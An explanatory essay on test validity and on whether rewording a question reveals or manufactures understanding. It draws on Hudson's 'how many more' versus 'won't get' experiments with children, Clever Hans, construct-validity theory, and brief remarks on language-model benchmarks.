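# Does a correct answer to a reworded test show understanding? Evidence from children's arithmetic and AI benchmarks

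## What a test score can and cannot show

When young children see a picture of five birds and three worms and are asked, "How many more birds than worms are there?", they often say five. The same children usually say two when asked, "How many birds won't get a worm?"

The answer to both questions is two. The psychologist Tom Hudson published the comparison in 1983, and researchers who study arithmetic stories still cite it to show how much depends on how a child interprets a question, as in *The nature of quantities influences the representation of arithmetic problems* (2023). In one group of 28 children, 64% correctly answered the question worded with "more", and all of them correctly answered the one worded with "won't get", according to *Children's Difficulty in Interpreting Japanese Differential Comparatives* (Arii, 2012).

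The meaning of the gap is less clear. The children may have been able to work out a difference all along but been confused by the phrase "how many more". In that case, the "won't get" question is the better test, because the other wording hid their ability. Or they may have been unable to work out a difference unaided, and the new wording gave them a method: give each bird a worm, then count the birds that have none. In that case, the higher score is little evidence of understanding, because the wording supplied the step that the tester wanted to check. The children's answers look the same either way. Researchers who test AI systems face this difficulty whenever a system fails a problem in one wording and solves it in another.

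### Ability and performance

Psychologists use the word *construct* for the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure, such as intelligence or anxiety. In the bird and worm case, the construct might be the ability to work out the difference in number between two small sets. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the tester has to infer the child's ability from an answer such as "five" or "two".

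Inferring understanding from a test score means inferring competence from performance. *Performance* is what someone does on a particular test, and *competence* is what that person is able to do. The two can differ widely. *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre, 2018) describes a 1974 experiment by Schaeffer, Eggleston and Scott in which many children could count a row of five to seven objects without a mistake, yet could not say how many there were when asked. A tester who scored only the counting would conclude that these children knew how to find the size of a set, while one who scored only the follow-up question would conclude that they did not. The children's competence is the same in both cases, and neither score is enough to establish it. They may not have known that the last word of a count gives the size of the set,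 or they may have known it but not understood what the adult wanted.

A test can mislead in two ways. It gives a *false negative* when someone who has the competence fails, as when a pupil who can divide gets the problem in a language she cannot read. It gives a *false positive* when someone who lacks the competence passes, as when a pupil ticks the right box by luck.

Two other sources of error are harder to spot than luck or a foreign language. One is the *task demand*, a difficulty in a test that has nothing to do with the construct. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, take the idea from research on children, who may fail because they do not understand the question, have to remember several things at once, or have to hold back a tempting response. A test with fewer task demands, they note, is not necessarily easier. Larger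 numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while putting the same sum in a story about marbles changes only the task demands. Removing such a demand makes a test "purer", in their word. They also concede that psychology has no precise definition of a task demand, so someone has to decide which difficulties belong to the construct.

The other hidden source of error is the *surface cue*, a feature of a test item that leads to the right answer without use of the construct. Surface cues are common in school arithmetic. *Word problems*, a review of research on why some arithmetic stories are harder than others, lists "left" and "less than" among the words that suggest subtraction, and cites eye-tracking studies in which people fixed on such words and chose an operation directly from them. A pupil who subtracts whenever "left" appears will answer many worksheet problems correctly, but will answer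 one instead of five when asked, "Anna left two books at school and has three at home; how many books does she own?"

### Clever Hans

One of the best-known false positives in psychology involves a horse called Hans, whom a man named von Osten was showing to visitors in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he seemed to add, read, tell the time, give the day of the week for a date and pick the wrong note out of a chord. Educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14, and a well-known zoologist declared in print that Hans could count and do sums. Sceptics suspected secret signals, but a professional trainer who spent a long time looking for them found none.

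In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes how he first tested the horse by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. When he showed Hans cards with numbers on them, 98% of the horse's answers were right if the questioner could see the card, and 8% were right if nobody present could see it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated each test with the sum known to them, he got 29 of 31 right.

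Von Osten's camp explained results of this kind by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer, lost respect for him and played about. If so, the failures were false negatives. Pfungst could rule out tiredness or a bad mood because he had alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he didn't. But alternation couldn't rule out a loss of respect, which would affect only the second kind of trial. To rule that out, Pfungst had to find out what Hans was using to get his answers.

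Pfungst fitted the horse, Hans, with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the difference. Hans relied on seeing the questioner. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and saw that after asking a question he bent his head and body slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked very slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this, and other successful questioners made the same movement. When a questioner deliberately suppressed it, Hans answered wrongly, and anyone who knew the signs could control his answers by giving them on purpose.

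This last step is the strongest part of the case. The trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer showed that Hans depended on something in his surroundings. Controlling the cue showed what it was, and made the story about lost respect unnecessary. Hans did have a remarkable ability to see tiny movements of a human head, though this was not the ability his admirers had in mind.

### Construct validity

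Pfungst could check whether the horse Hans got a sum right, so the only doubt was how Hans arrived at the answer. Many psychological tests cannot be checked this way. For example, no one can look up how anxious a person is and compare it with their score on an anxiety questionnaire. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the first full account of how to justify such a test. It defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct the tester names.

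Their main example is an imaginary test X. Students who score high on it tend to have sweatier palms when told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation is 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is enough to support a prediction about sweating, but not the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might equally measure academic ambition, since the students who care most about their marks would also sweat most at bad news.

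To separate them, Cronbach and Meehl ask what else each reading predicts. If X measures anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to people who live with them, and painful electric shocks should disturb their thinking more than other people's. In the example both predictions hold, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.55. If X measures ambition, scores should go with the kind of career a student wants, but here the correlation is negligible, so they call it "fairly safe" to drop the ambition reading. The argument for anxiety rests on all three results together, because that reading predicts the two relations that were found and not the one that was absent. Psychologists have since proposed rival theories of validity, but the bird and worm problem needs this kind of argument, which tests two explanations of one score by finding something else they predict differently.

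### Too hard or too easy for the wrong reason

Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what a score means, not of the test itself. For example, the same "more" question could be a good test of whether a child has learned a certain English construction and a poor test of whether the child can find a difference.

Messick named two ways a claim of this kind can go wrong. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when the test covers too little of the construct, as when a "mathematics" test contains only addition. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores depend partly on something other than the construct. He thought every test had both faults to some extent.

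A score can be too low or too high when it depends on something other than what the test is meant to measure. A history exam written in dense prose gives weak readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves. Messick's examples of tests made too easy are stray clues in the format of a question, a reading passage that some pupils already know, and a sight-reading exercise using a piece the musician has already practised. In the terms used above, an irrelevant difficulty is a task demand and produces false negatives, while an irrelevant help, such as a surface cue, produces false positives.

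When a tester rewords a question and scores go up, the new wording may have removed an irrelevant difficulty, which makes the test better, or added irrelevant help, which makes it worse. Coaching for exams can also raise scores in either way. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, point out that practice with a test's format can reduce anxiety, so that scores that used to be invalidly low become "validly higher". A coach who hands out the actual questions would raise scores too, but make them less valid.

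Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". He notes that skill in explaining mathematics looks irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet the American association of mathematics teachers counts it as part of a broader construct called mathematical power. A teacher might likewise say that knowing what "how many more" means is part of knowing arithmetic, in which case a child who fails the "more" question has failed it fairly. The same wording can also make the question too easy for some children. *Word problems* lists "more than" among the expressions that readers take as a signal to subtract, so an older pupil might get the "more" question right by habit, with little thought about birds or worms.

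### What "understanding" means here

People disagree about what understanding is, so testing for it requires a clear definition. Here, understanding means an ability that carries over to other tasks that need the same idea. A child who understands the difference between five and three should be able to say how many more worms are needed if there are five birds, three worms, and every bird must get one. The child should also be able to solve the same problem with children and chairs.

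Success across many tasks is evidence of understanding only if the tasks depend on the same idea and don't share a cue that gives away the answer. The horse Clever Hans succeeded with sums, clocks and chords because a questioner who knew the answer stood beside him every time and unintentionally signaled it.

Some philosophers hold that a system could answer every task correctly and still not understand, if the right kind of thing was not going on inside it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, distinguishes possessing reasoning as an internal attribute from merely showing patterns of behaviour that resemble it in humans, and finds it unclear what possessing it would mean for an AI system. The definition by carry-over does not settle that dispute, but it is enough for the puzzle about the birds, because the two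 explanations of the children's success lead to different predictions about what those children should be able to do next.

### Language models, prompts and benchmarks

Among AI systems, this puzzle arises most often with language models, which are programs that take in text and assign a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. A model writes by picking a likely continuation, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text to produce these probabilities, and usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A tester can reword the *prompt*, the text a person gives the model to respond to, just as Hudson reworded questions for the children.

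A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic stories at primary-school level. The construct is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer the stories, and an answer scores only if it matches the stored one exactly. A benchmark is built much like a psychological test, and its scores can likewise be too low or too high. Of the 445 benchmarks the paper reviews, about a fifth require answers in a particular format, which some models have trouble producing, so a model can lose marks even when its reasoning is sound. And 38% reuse questions from older benchmarks or human exams. Such questions are more likely to have appeared in the model's training text, and if they did, the model is in much the same position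 as the musician who has already practised the piece.

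## Hudson's experiments with birds and worms

When Hudson published his experiments in *Child Development* in 1983, researchers already knew that young children do badly on story problems that ask them to compare two amounts. Cividanes-Lago (1993), in *Children's Understanding of Quantity and Their Ability to Use Graphical Information*, reviews a 1981 experiment in which Riley read arithmetic stories aloud, gave the children blocks to work with and kept every sum below ten. Among the five-to-six-year-olds, 70% could solve stories that put two sets together ("How many apples do they have altogether?") and 67% could solve stories in which a set grew or shrank. Only 19% could solve comparisons, such as how many more books Mary has than John if she has six and he has four.

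Children of that age could often do the equivalent calculation in another kind of story, so the arithmetic alone did not explain their difficulty. Hudson asked for the same number in different words to test whether the wording was the cause.

### The pictures and the questions

Hudson showed eight pictures to 64 children aged four to eight. Each picture had two sets of things, such as birds and worms or children and balloons. He first used the standard wording, "How many more birds than worms are there?" After a short interval, he returned to the pictures and said, "Suppose the birds all race over and each one tries to get a worm!" He then asked, "How many birds won't get a worm?"

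Cividanes-Lago describes the procedure this way. The linguist Arii writes instead that half the problems used each wording, which might mean that a child heard only one question about each picture. But Arii also reports that Hudson arranged his eight pairs of numbers into two randomly ordered sequences. He would need both sequences if each child answered eight questions in one wording and eight in the other, so the two accounts are probably compatible. Since the same children answered both kinds of question, the gap can't have arisen because abler children got the easier kind.

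No set had more than five things. The pairs were 3 and 2, 4 and 3, 5 and 4 (which came up twice), 3 and 1, 5 and 3, 4 and 1, and 5 and 2, so the right answer was always one, two or three. A child who names the size of the larger set, names the size of the smaller set, or counts everything in the picture gets all eight wrong. A child who says "one" every time is harder to detect, because "one" is the right answer to half of them.

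Hudson also arranged the items so that no pairs stood out. In the story, every bird would go for a worm, but the picture didn't show which bird would get which worm, so the child still had to match them.

### The scores

In kindergarten, when American children are about five, 25% of children answered the "more" question correctly and 96% answered the "won't get" question correctly (Gros, Thibaut and Sander, 2020, *Semantic congruence in arithmetic*).

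The 28 children who scored 64% and 100% were older. Arii gives their ages as six and a half to seven years eight months, with a mean of seven, about the age of American first-graders. Cividanes-Lago gives the 64% and 100% scores for all 64 children, but the whole group can't have scored 100% on the "won't get" question if some of the kindergarten children failed it.

The "more" score more than doubles between the two groups, while the "won't get" score was already so high that it could hardly rise. So children learn something between five and seven that helps them answer the "more" question, but nearly all of them could answer the "won't get" question without it. Hudson thought they were learning a piece of English. The figures would look the same if they were learning that they can answer questions about "more" by matching things up.

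In 1985 De Corte, Verschaffel and De Win tried a similar change of wording with first- and second-graders. In one of their standard problems, Pete had eight apples and Ann had three, and the children had to say how many more Pete had. In the reworded version, there were eight riders but only three horses, and the children had to say how many riders wouldn't get a horse. The results, as Gros and colleagues report them, are below, next to Hudson's.

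| Children | Correct, "more" wording | Correct, "won't get" wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hudson, kindergarten | 25% | 96% |
| Hudson, mean age seven | 64% | 100% |
| De Corte and colleagues, first grade | 47% | 70% |
| De Corte and colleagues, second grade | 76% | 90% |

The new wording helped every group, but it helped De Corte's children less, and three in ten of the first-graders failed even the easier version. Larger numbers may be part of the reason, since no set in Hudson's pictures had as many as eight items.

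Carpenter, Hiebert and Moser asked 43 children with an average age of five how many more prizes Connie had won than Mark, and the children did quite well. Cividanes-Lago notes that other experimenters found otherwise. Still, the result suggests that the size of Hudson's gap depends partly on the particular children or story.

### The wrong answer

Children who got the "more" question wrong usually gave the size of the larger set, answering "five" for five birds and three worms. Arii (2013), in *A Note on Japanese Children's Absolute Interpretation of Differential Verbal Expressions*, describes the same mistake with five children and three balloons.

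A child who tried to work out the difference and made a mistake would more likely say "one" or "three". "Five" is the right answer to the simpler question of how many birds there are.

De Corte and Verschaffel found the same mistake when they told 30 five-year-olds that Pete had three apples and Ann had eight, and asked how many more Ann had. Six of the children got it right, and about half said "eight". In another story, Pete had three apples and Ann had six more than Pete, and the children had to say how many Ann had. About half said "six". This question was a plain "how many", so the trouble must have come from the statement before it. The children seem to have taken "six more apples than Pete" to mean "six apples".

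Arii's work with Japanese-speaking children shows what they thought the words meant. Arii first checked that the sixteen children, with a mean age of five years and three months, could do simple sums and knew the words for "more" and "fewer". The children then heard stories in which, for example, a dog caught three fish and a cat caught two, and a puppet said how many more fish the dog had. When the puppet gave the right answer, "one", the children accepted it in only 19 of 48 trials, and those who rejected it explained that the dog had caught three. When the puppet said "two", which is wrong on any reading, the children objected in 73% of trials that the dog had three fish. Some of them said the puppet was wrong because the dog had "three more". These children were using the whole phrase with the wrong meaning, rather than picking out the number and ignoring the word next to it.

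Hudson also tried questions with "less", "taller", "longer" and "older", and Arii reports that children misread these in the same way. Arii tested "taller" with a picture of horses and a made-up unit of length. The experimenter pointed to a horse one unit tall and asked five- and six-year-olds which horse was two units taller. Many chose the horse that was two units tall, and the children picked the right horse in only 32 of 90 trials. If the word "more" were the only problem, a question about "taller" should have been easier.

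Hudson also ran an experiment with the birds and worms lined up in rows, so that the matching was plain to see. Many children still gave the size of the larger set when he asked the "more" question. This is good evidence against the explanation that the children knew what Hudson wanted but couldn't sort out a jumbled picture, because such children could more or less have read the answer off the rows. But the result doesn't show whether the problem was with language or with the children's grasp of number. Children who thought the question was how many birds there were would have no reason to look at the ends of the rows, and neither would children who understood the sentence but didn't realise that the unmatched birds were the answer.

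### How children solved the "won't get" question

Hudson later repeated the experiment with 30 children aged four and five, to see how they worked out their answers to the "won't get" question. A child could match the birds to the worms by eye, as the story suggests, and count only at the end. Cividanes-Lago reports that the children relied on counting rather than matching by eye.

Arii's description gives pairing a larger role. In it, most children used one of two methods. Some matched items in the two sets and counted the ones without a partner. Others counted the smaller set, counted off the same number in the larger set, and then counted what remained. With five birds and three worms, a child using the second method counts the worms ("one, two, three"), counts off three of the birds, and then counts the other birds ("one, two").

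A child who counts the worms and then counts off that many birds is doing something that isn't described in the story of the race. The child has to see that three worms are enough for exactly three birds, whichever birds they are, so the number can stand in for the pairs. That takes some understanding of number, so it seems wrong to explain these children's correct answers by the wording alone. But a child can do all this without thinking of the answer as the difference between five and three, or connecting it with subtraction.

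### What Hudson concluded

Hudson concluded that the children could already make correspondences between small sets and find the exact difference between them, but failed the "more" question because they misinterpreted or didn't properly understand questions of the form "How many [comparative word] ... than ...?" On this view, the low scores are false negatives, and the phrase "how many more than" is a task demand.

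The evidence better supports a difficulty with the whole construction than Arii's simpler conclusion that children have difficulty with the meaning of "more". The children in the puppet experiment understood "more" in simpler sentences but went wrong when asked *how many* more. Hudson's results with "taller" and "older" also suggest that the difficulty isn't tied to a single word.

Cividanes-Lago reports a slightly different version of the conclusion, in which the children had the procedures they needed but occasionally failed to "integrate computation into the total solution" of a problem. A child might understand the sentence and know how to match two sets, but still not see that matching would answer the question. That would be a failure to connect a method with a problem, which isn't obviously a difficulty with English.

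### What the design leaves open

Hudson asked the "more" question first and the "won't get" question second, so by the time the children heard about the race, they had already studied pictures of this kind and perhaps counted what was in them. This probably explains little of the jump from 25% to 96%, but measuring its effect would require a second group that got the questions in the opposite order. If that group did better on the "more" question, having just solved the "won't get" question, that would also suggest that children could see the connection between the two once they had a method.

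The groups were also small. Among the 28 older children, the rise from 64% to 100% represents ten children, and each child changes the score by nearly four percentage points. The kindergarten gap is too wide to be due to chance in any group of reasonable size, but the exact percentages and the apparent rate of improvement with age are less reliable.

The small numbers in the pictures are another limitation. When only one, two or three birds don't get a worm, some children may see the answer almost at a glance. Nearly every child passed the "won't get" question, so it couldn't distinguish children who understood differences well from those who could only just manage five birds and three worms.

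Hudson also changed the wording in two ways at once. He dropped the phrase "how many more than", and he added a race in which each bird tries to get a worm. Two later critics, Nunes and Bryant, regarded the race as a cue to match the sets. Hudson could have told the story of the race and then asked how many more birds than worms there were. If the children had still said "five", the phrase would have been the more likely cause of their difficulty. If they had said "two", the story would have explained much of their success on the reworded question.

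The most serious gap is the lack of a third task that requires finding the difference but uses neither wording. For example, Hudson could have asked the children to fetch, in a single trip, just enough extra worms for every bird to have one. If the children who had said "five" came back with two worms, this would have shown that they could find a difference without hearing about a race or about birds that don't get a worm.

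## Did the new question remove an obstacle or change the task?

In 2012 Arii ran a task close to that missing one with Japanese children. An experimenter said that a dog and a cat should get the same number of candies, then gave the dog three and the cat two. The child had a box of candies within reach and was told only "Make them the same." The story had no race, both animals got candies, and the instruction contained no word for "more". Twenty children with a mean age of five did several such tasks, and all of them got every one right by giving candies to one animal or taking them from the other.

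The same children also heard a puppet say how many more candies the dog had. When the puppet gave the right answer, "one", only 8 of the 20 accepted it. When it said "three", which is the dog's total, 15 accepted it. So most of these children could make two sets equal, but took a question about the difference to be about the larger set.

That result is less decisive support for Hudson than it seems, because a child faced with three candies and two can add one, look again and stop, without working out a number. Arii can't tell whether the children matched the candies or subtracted. She also points out that "how many more" takes extra steps. The child has to decide which set is larger, treat the smaller one as the standard, and work out how far the larger one exceeds it. A child might be able to make two sets equal without being able to do this.

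Hudson's explanation, which Arii calls the *linguistic hypothesis*, is that the children can find a difference but don't understand the "more" question. Two Oxford psychologists, Terezinha Nunes and Peter Bryant, hold the rival *cognitive hypothesis*. They think the "more" question requires a kind of thinking that the children can't yet do, and that the "won't get" question lets them avoid it.

### Evidence that children misread the question

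Five-year-olds know the word "more". Nunes and Bryant report in *Key understandings in mathematics learning, Paper 2* that before one of his experiments, Hudson asked children questions such as whether there were more red chips or more white chips, and they could answer. He therefore blamed the longer phrase, "how many more".

Some of the best evidence that misreading produces wrong answers comes from research on arithmetic stories in general. In *The role of understanding in solving word problems* (1988), Cummins and colleagues had children repeat stories from memory, either before or after solving them, and make up the final question for stories that lacked one. According to Koedinger and Nathan (2004), the children were first-graders, and the experiments covered 18 types of problem, each presented both as a story and in numerals. Children who solved a problem correctly also tended to remember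 its structure and make up a suitable question. The wrong answers were correct answers to a different problem, the one the child had understood. The children in Hudson's study who said "five" fit this pattern.

Cummins and colleagues also built a computer simulation of a child solving such stories. They reproduced the children's pattern of errors by changing how the program interpreted language, rather than what it knew about how sets are related. Misreading would therefore be enough to produce the errors.

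It's harder to show that misreading came first. The German psychologist Elsbeth Stern describes the same children as mentally rearranging the story to fit their mistake. If she is right, a faulty retelling could result from the difficulty rather than cause it. A child who doesn't understand "two more than" may remember a version of the story that makes sense to him.

A more direct check is to change the text and compare the scores. Besides the riders and horses, De Corte, Verschaffel and De Win tried a story in which Bob got two cookies and now has five, and asked children how many he had in the beginning. Only 36% solved it, while 55% solved a longer version in which Bob had some cookies and then got two more, as Gros and colleagues report. The extra sentence says only that Bob had some cookies to start with, which an adult would take for granted, and gives no number or method.

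The rewording fairly clearly removed an obstacle, but it gives Hudson only limited support. Bob's story describes a change in one amount rather than a comparison of two, so it shows only that a terse text can hide an ability. The easier version also contains the word "more", which the harder one lacks, so children's difficulty with comparisons can't be a difficulty with every use of that word.

Vicente Martín, Orrantia Rodríguez and Verschaffel (2007), in *Influence of situational and conceptual rewording on word problem solving*, distinguish between rewording that fills out a problem's story and rewording that makes clearer how its amounts are related. The sentence about Bob's first cookies does the second. Hudson's race does both. It gives the birds a reason to move, and it pairs each bird with a worm, which is the part Nunes and Bryant object to.

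### Quantities and relations

A number can express a *quantity*, such as five birds, or a *relation* between two quantities, such as two more birds than worms. Nunes and Bryant, in *Key understandings in mathematics learning, Paper 4*, explain the difference by swapping the noun. If a class has 20 children and 17 books, we can say there are three more children than books or three fewer books than children, because the number describes how the two amounts compare. Swapping the noun in a quantity changes its meaning, since three children are not the same as three books.

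The answer to the "won't get" question is a quantity. Once three of the birds have a worm, a child can point to the two birds left and count them, but nobody can point to "two more than". Nunes and Bryant make the same switch with a class of eight boys and six girls. Children find it hard to say how many more boys than girls there are, and much easier to say how many boys won't find a girl to dance with.

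A child who answers correctly may still have the same confusion. Nunes and Bryant suggest that a child who says there are three more children than books might be thinking only of "the poor little things" who will have to go without. If so, a correct answer to the "more" question doesn't prove that the child has grasped a relation either.

Nunes and Bryant also object that the race cues children to match the sets, and they offer an explanation of why the "more" question is hard without such a cue. According to Arii's summary of their 1996 book, young children think of adding and subtracting as things arriving or going away, and nothing arrives or goes away in a still picture of birds and worms. A child might know how to match and how to subtract, but see no reason to do either.

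Children can certainly match things before they connect matching with numbers. Many four-year-olds can share sweets fairly between two dolls, one for you and one for me. But if they then count one doll's sweets and someone asks how many the other doll has, about 60% say they don't know, according to Nunes and Bryant. Hudson's youngest group, nursery children with a mean age of four years and nine months, already scored 83% on the "won't get" question and only 17% on "more". (Nunes and Bryant put the mean age of his kindergarten group at six years and three months, so those children were older than the word "kindergarten" suggests.)

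Showing that relations are hard in themselves requires problems about relations that avoid the phrase "how many more". The French psychologist Gérard Vergnaud compared two stories about marbles. In one, Pierre has six marbles and loses four, and the child says how many he has left. In the other, Paul wins six marbles in one game and loses four in the next, and the child says how he did overall. Both problems are solved by subtracting four from six, but children can't count Paul's marbles because the story doesn't say how many he had. By about seven, 80% of French children could solve Pierre's problem, but they needed two more years to do as well on Paul's.

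Another French researcher, Marthe, gave students aged 11 to 15 problems about debts. In one, Mr Dupont owes Mr Henry 684 francs, and Mr Henry also owes Mr Dupont money. When they settle up, Mr Dupont has to pay 327 francs. How much did Mr Henry owe? Students found problems like this harder than stories about a change in one amount, even though both kinds had the same underlying equation. The gap was 20 percentage points for the younger students and 10 for the older ones.

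Hudson's explanation can't account for these results, because the problems don't involve the phrase "how many more". But they also differ considerably from Hudson's bird problems. The biggest effect in Marthe's data came from whether the numbers had the same sign or opposite signs, a distinction that doesn't arise in Hudson's pictures. Nunes and Bryant add that large studies of this kind are scarce.

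A training experiment comes closer to an answer. Arii reports that Nunes and Bryant taught Brazilian children to connect matching with adding and subtracting, and that the children then did significantly better on comparison problems. If the children's difficulty had been purely grammatical, these lessons should not have helped. But the lessons dealt with comparisons, so the children may have learned from them what "how many more" means.

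Even the typical wrong answer fits both explanations. Nunes and Bryant describe pupils who read that Tom and Fred together had 17 more apples than Rhoda and write that Tom and Fred had 17 apples. A linguist would say the pupils misread the phrase, while Nunes and Bryant say they mistook a relation for a quantity. Children aged seven to nine got better at such problems when they learned to write "plus 17" for a relation, but they were still tempted to treat the relation as a number of apples.

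Nunes and Bryant concede that Hudson's scores can't show whether children found the phrase or the relation hard, because he couldn't turn a question about a relation into one about a quantity without also changing the words. They remain unconvinced by his conclusion and note that Stern accepted both explanations in 2005.

### "Increased by two"

If children fail comparisons because nothing in the picture moves, they should do better with a sentence that describes a change. Arii tested this with "The number of the boy's pineapples has increased by two."

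Arii ran the first version with 15 children whose mean age was six. In the story, a boy and a girl each put one pineapple into a magic box that could change the size or number of things. The girl's pineapple came out unchanged. A puppet predicted that the number of the boy's pineapples had increased by two, and the child being tested then saw the result and judged whether the puppet was right. When the boy had three pineapples, the prediction was true, but the children accepted it in only 19 of 45 trials. In other stories, one item became two, so the prediction was false, but the children accepted it in 28 of 45 trials. They seem to have taken "increased by two" to mean "is now two".

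The same children also judged sentences with "two more" in place of "increased by two", more than a week apart from this test. They misread "two more" in 73% of trials and "increased by two" in 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Children who misread one phrase generally misread the other. English-speaking children make the same mistake with "more", so it can't be due only to Japanese adjectives lacking an ending like the English "-er".

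Arii later found a flaw in this design. The last picture showed the boy and the girl side by side, so the children may have compared the boy's pineapples with the girl's, and then the problem was a comparison after all. She therefore repeated the experiment with one character, this time with 20 children whose mean age was five and a half. Arii's results were:

| What happened | The puppet's prediction | Children who misread it should | Trials in which children accepted it |
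| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One became three | "Increased by two" (true) | reject it | 17 of 60 |
| One became two | "Increased by two" (false) | accept it | 36 of 60 |
| One became three | "Increased by one" (false) | reject it | 7 of 60 |

The last row matters because a child who says yes to everything would give the same answers in the middle row as a child who misreads the sentence. These children rejected the last row's prediction, which was wrong on either reading, so they weren't saying yes to everything. Twelve of the 20 consistently misread the sentence, five consistently understood it, and three gave mixed answers.

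This is a good reply to the claim that children fail because a comparison is static, but a weaker one to the rest of the cognitive hypothesis. The change took place inside the box and the pictures showed only before and after, so the children never saw anything arrive. More importantly, the two in "increased by two" still describes how the number after the change relates to the number before, not the size of any set in the final picture. A child who can attach numbers only to things he can count would fail here too, however well he knew the grammar.

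Arii says the finding can't show whether the source of the children's difficulty is linguistic or cognitive. She concludes only that children have trouble attaching a number to a difference.

She proposes a further test without numbers. Suppose a girl has a lot of juice and a boy has slightly less. An adult will agree that the girl has "a little more juice". A child who misreads the phrase as "a little juice" will object that she has a lot. If children who fail with "two more" succeed with "a little more", they can think about differences but have trouble with phrases that include a number.

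Failure would be harder to interpret, because children may need the language to have the thought, an idea Arii takes from the psychologist Spelke. Rats can learn that food is in the north-east corner of a box, or that it is near a white cylinder, but they have trouble learning that it is north-east of the cylinder. Young children have a similar limitation until about six, around when they master "left" and "right". Similarly, a child who can compare, count and match might be unable to combine those abilities until he has learned a sentence that expresses a difference. Both hypotheses would then be true of the same child. But the evidence from "left" and "right" is only that the two changes happen at about the same age, and nobody in these experiments taught children the sentence to see whether the thought followed.

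### Two meanings of "more"

Cividanes-Lago, whose thesis Bryant supervised, argued that the structure of the problem and its language together cause difficulty. She used Moore and Frye's 1986 distinction between two meanings of "more". In "more milk", the word means an addition to what is already there, which children understand by about the age of two. In "the girl has more sweets than the boy", it compares two amounts that stay as they are. Moore and Frye thought that children learn this second meaning later.

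Cividanes-Lago showed pictures of a girl's sweets and a boy's sweets to 18 Oxford children, mostly five-year-olds. She asked either "How many more sweets does the girl have than the boy?" or how many more the boy would need to have the same as the girl. The children chose from five possible answers. Out of four questions of each kind, they averaged 2.89 correct answers when she asked how many more the boy needed and 1.83 when she asked how many more the girl had. The girl always had seven sweets, and seven was always among the choices, so a child could make the usual mistake of giving the girl's total on either question. Cividanes-Lago had picked the children with the highest scores on tests that included vocabulary and arithmetic, so weak pupils are unlikely to explain the gap. A group with a mean age of seven got nearly everything right.

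Both questions need the same subtraction and both contain "more". Cividanes-Lago counts this against Hudson's explanation, since a problem with "more" should affect both equally. But Hudson blamed the whole phrase "how many more ... than", and the question about what the boy needs doesn't contain "than", so his explanation is still possible. Nunes and Bryant's is too, because asking what the boy needs suggests giving him sweets until he catches up.

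Her results with "less" are more telling. When she repeated the experiment on a computer with five- and six-year-olds, the children mostly got the questions with "less" wrong. Taking something away until two amounts are equal is as much an action as adding to one of them, so the child needs to understand the word that describes the action as well as have an action to carry out. This supports her view that the two difficulties combine.

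She also noticed that children who went wrong often picked the answer that was the same height as one of the two amounts in the picture. In her last experiment, none of the choices matched either amount, and the gap between the two kinds of question disappeared. Cividanes-Lago takes this as a sign that the structure of comparison problems had been getting in the children's way. But the gap could equally have disappeared because she had removed the wrong answers they had been choosing. A child who thinks the question is how much the girl has, and can't find that amount among the choices, has to pick something else, and will sometimes be right.

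### What the child pictures

In Gros, Thibaut and Sander's model, a child who hears a problem imagines the situation it describes. He combines everyday knowledge about the things in the story with whatever mathematics he knows, and forms an idea of how the things are related. That idea may lead straight to a calculation. If it doesn't, he has to set the everyday knowledge aside and work out the relations again from the mathematics. This takes effort, and many children don't manage it.

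A child who hears "How many more birds than worms?" pictures two separate groups of animals, and nothing about them suggests what to do next. The version with the race uses the fact that birds eat worms, so the child pictures three birds with a worm each and two birds with none.

Some of the best support for this comes from a problem that is hard to misread. Coquin-Viennot and Moreau told pupils that a florist was preparing five roses and seven tulips for each of 14 prize candidates, and asked how many flowers the florist used. Among fifth-graders, 44% added five and seven first and then multiplied by 14. When the story called the flowers a bouquet, 68% did so. The word "bouquet" changed how the pupils grouped the flowers, and therefore which method they used. It didn't clear up a misunderstanding or give away the answer, since both methods give 168.

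Hudson's rewording may have worked in the same way, by making children think of a different situation. If it did, the model supports the hypothesis that the new question changed the task more than the hypothesis that it removed an obstacle. Gros and colleagues say children can solve the reworded problem about riders and horses without the mathematical knowledge that the standard version requires, because they only need to know that a rider rides a horse. If so, a correct answer to the new question is no evidence that the child has that knowledge.

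The model is plausible but hard to test. Gros and colleagues applied it to experiments whose results they already knew, and "everyday knowledge" is flexible enough to explain many results afterwards. They also assume that the "won't get" version leads children to count up from three to five, but most of the children Hudson watched found the answer another way. A new experiment could test the model more strictly. Children know from everyday life that birds go with worms and children with balloons. If that knowledge is why the new wording helps, a race in which each bird tries to get a pebble should help less.

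### Which ability the question tests

Whether Hudson removed an obstacle depends on which ability he wanted to measure. If he wanted to measure the ability to match two small sets and count what is left over, the "won't get" question is a fair test and the "more" question is a poor one. Most of the kindergarten children who failed the "more" question could do this, but its wording hid their ability. Hudson describes this same ability when he says that children can make correspondences between small sets, and the evidence supports his claim.

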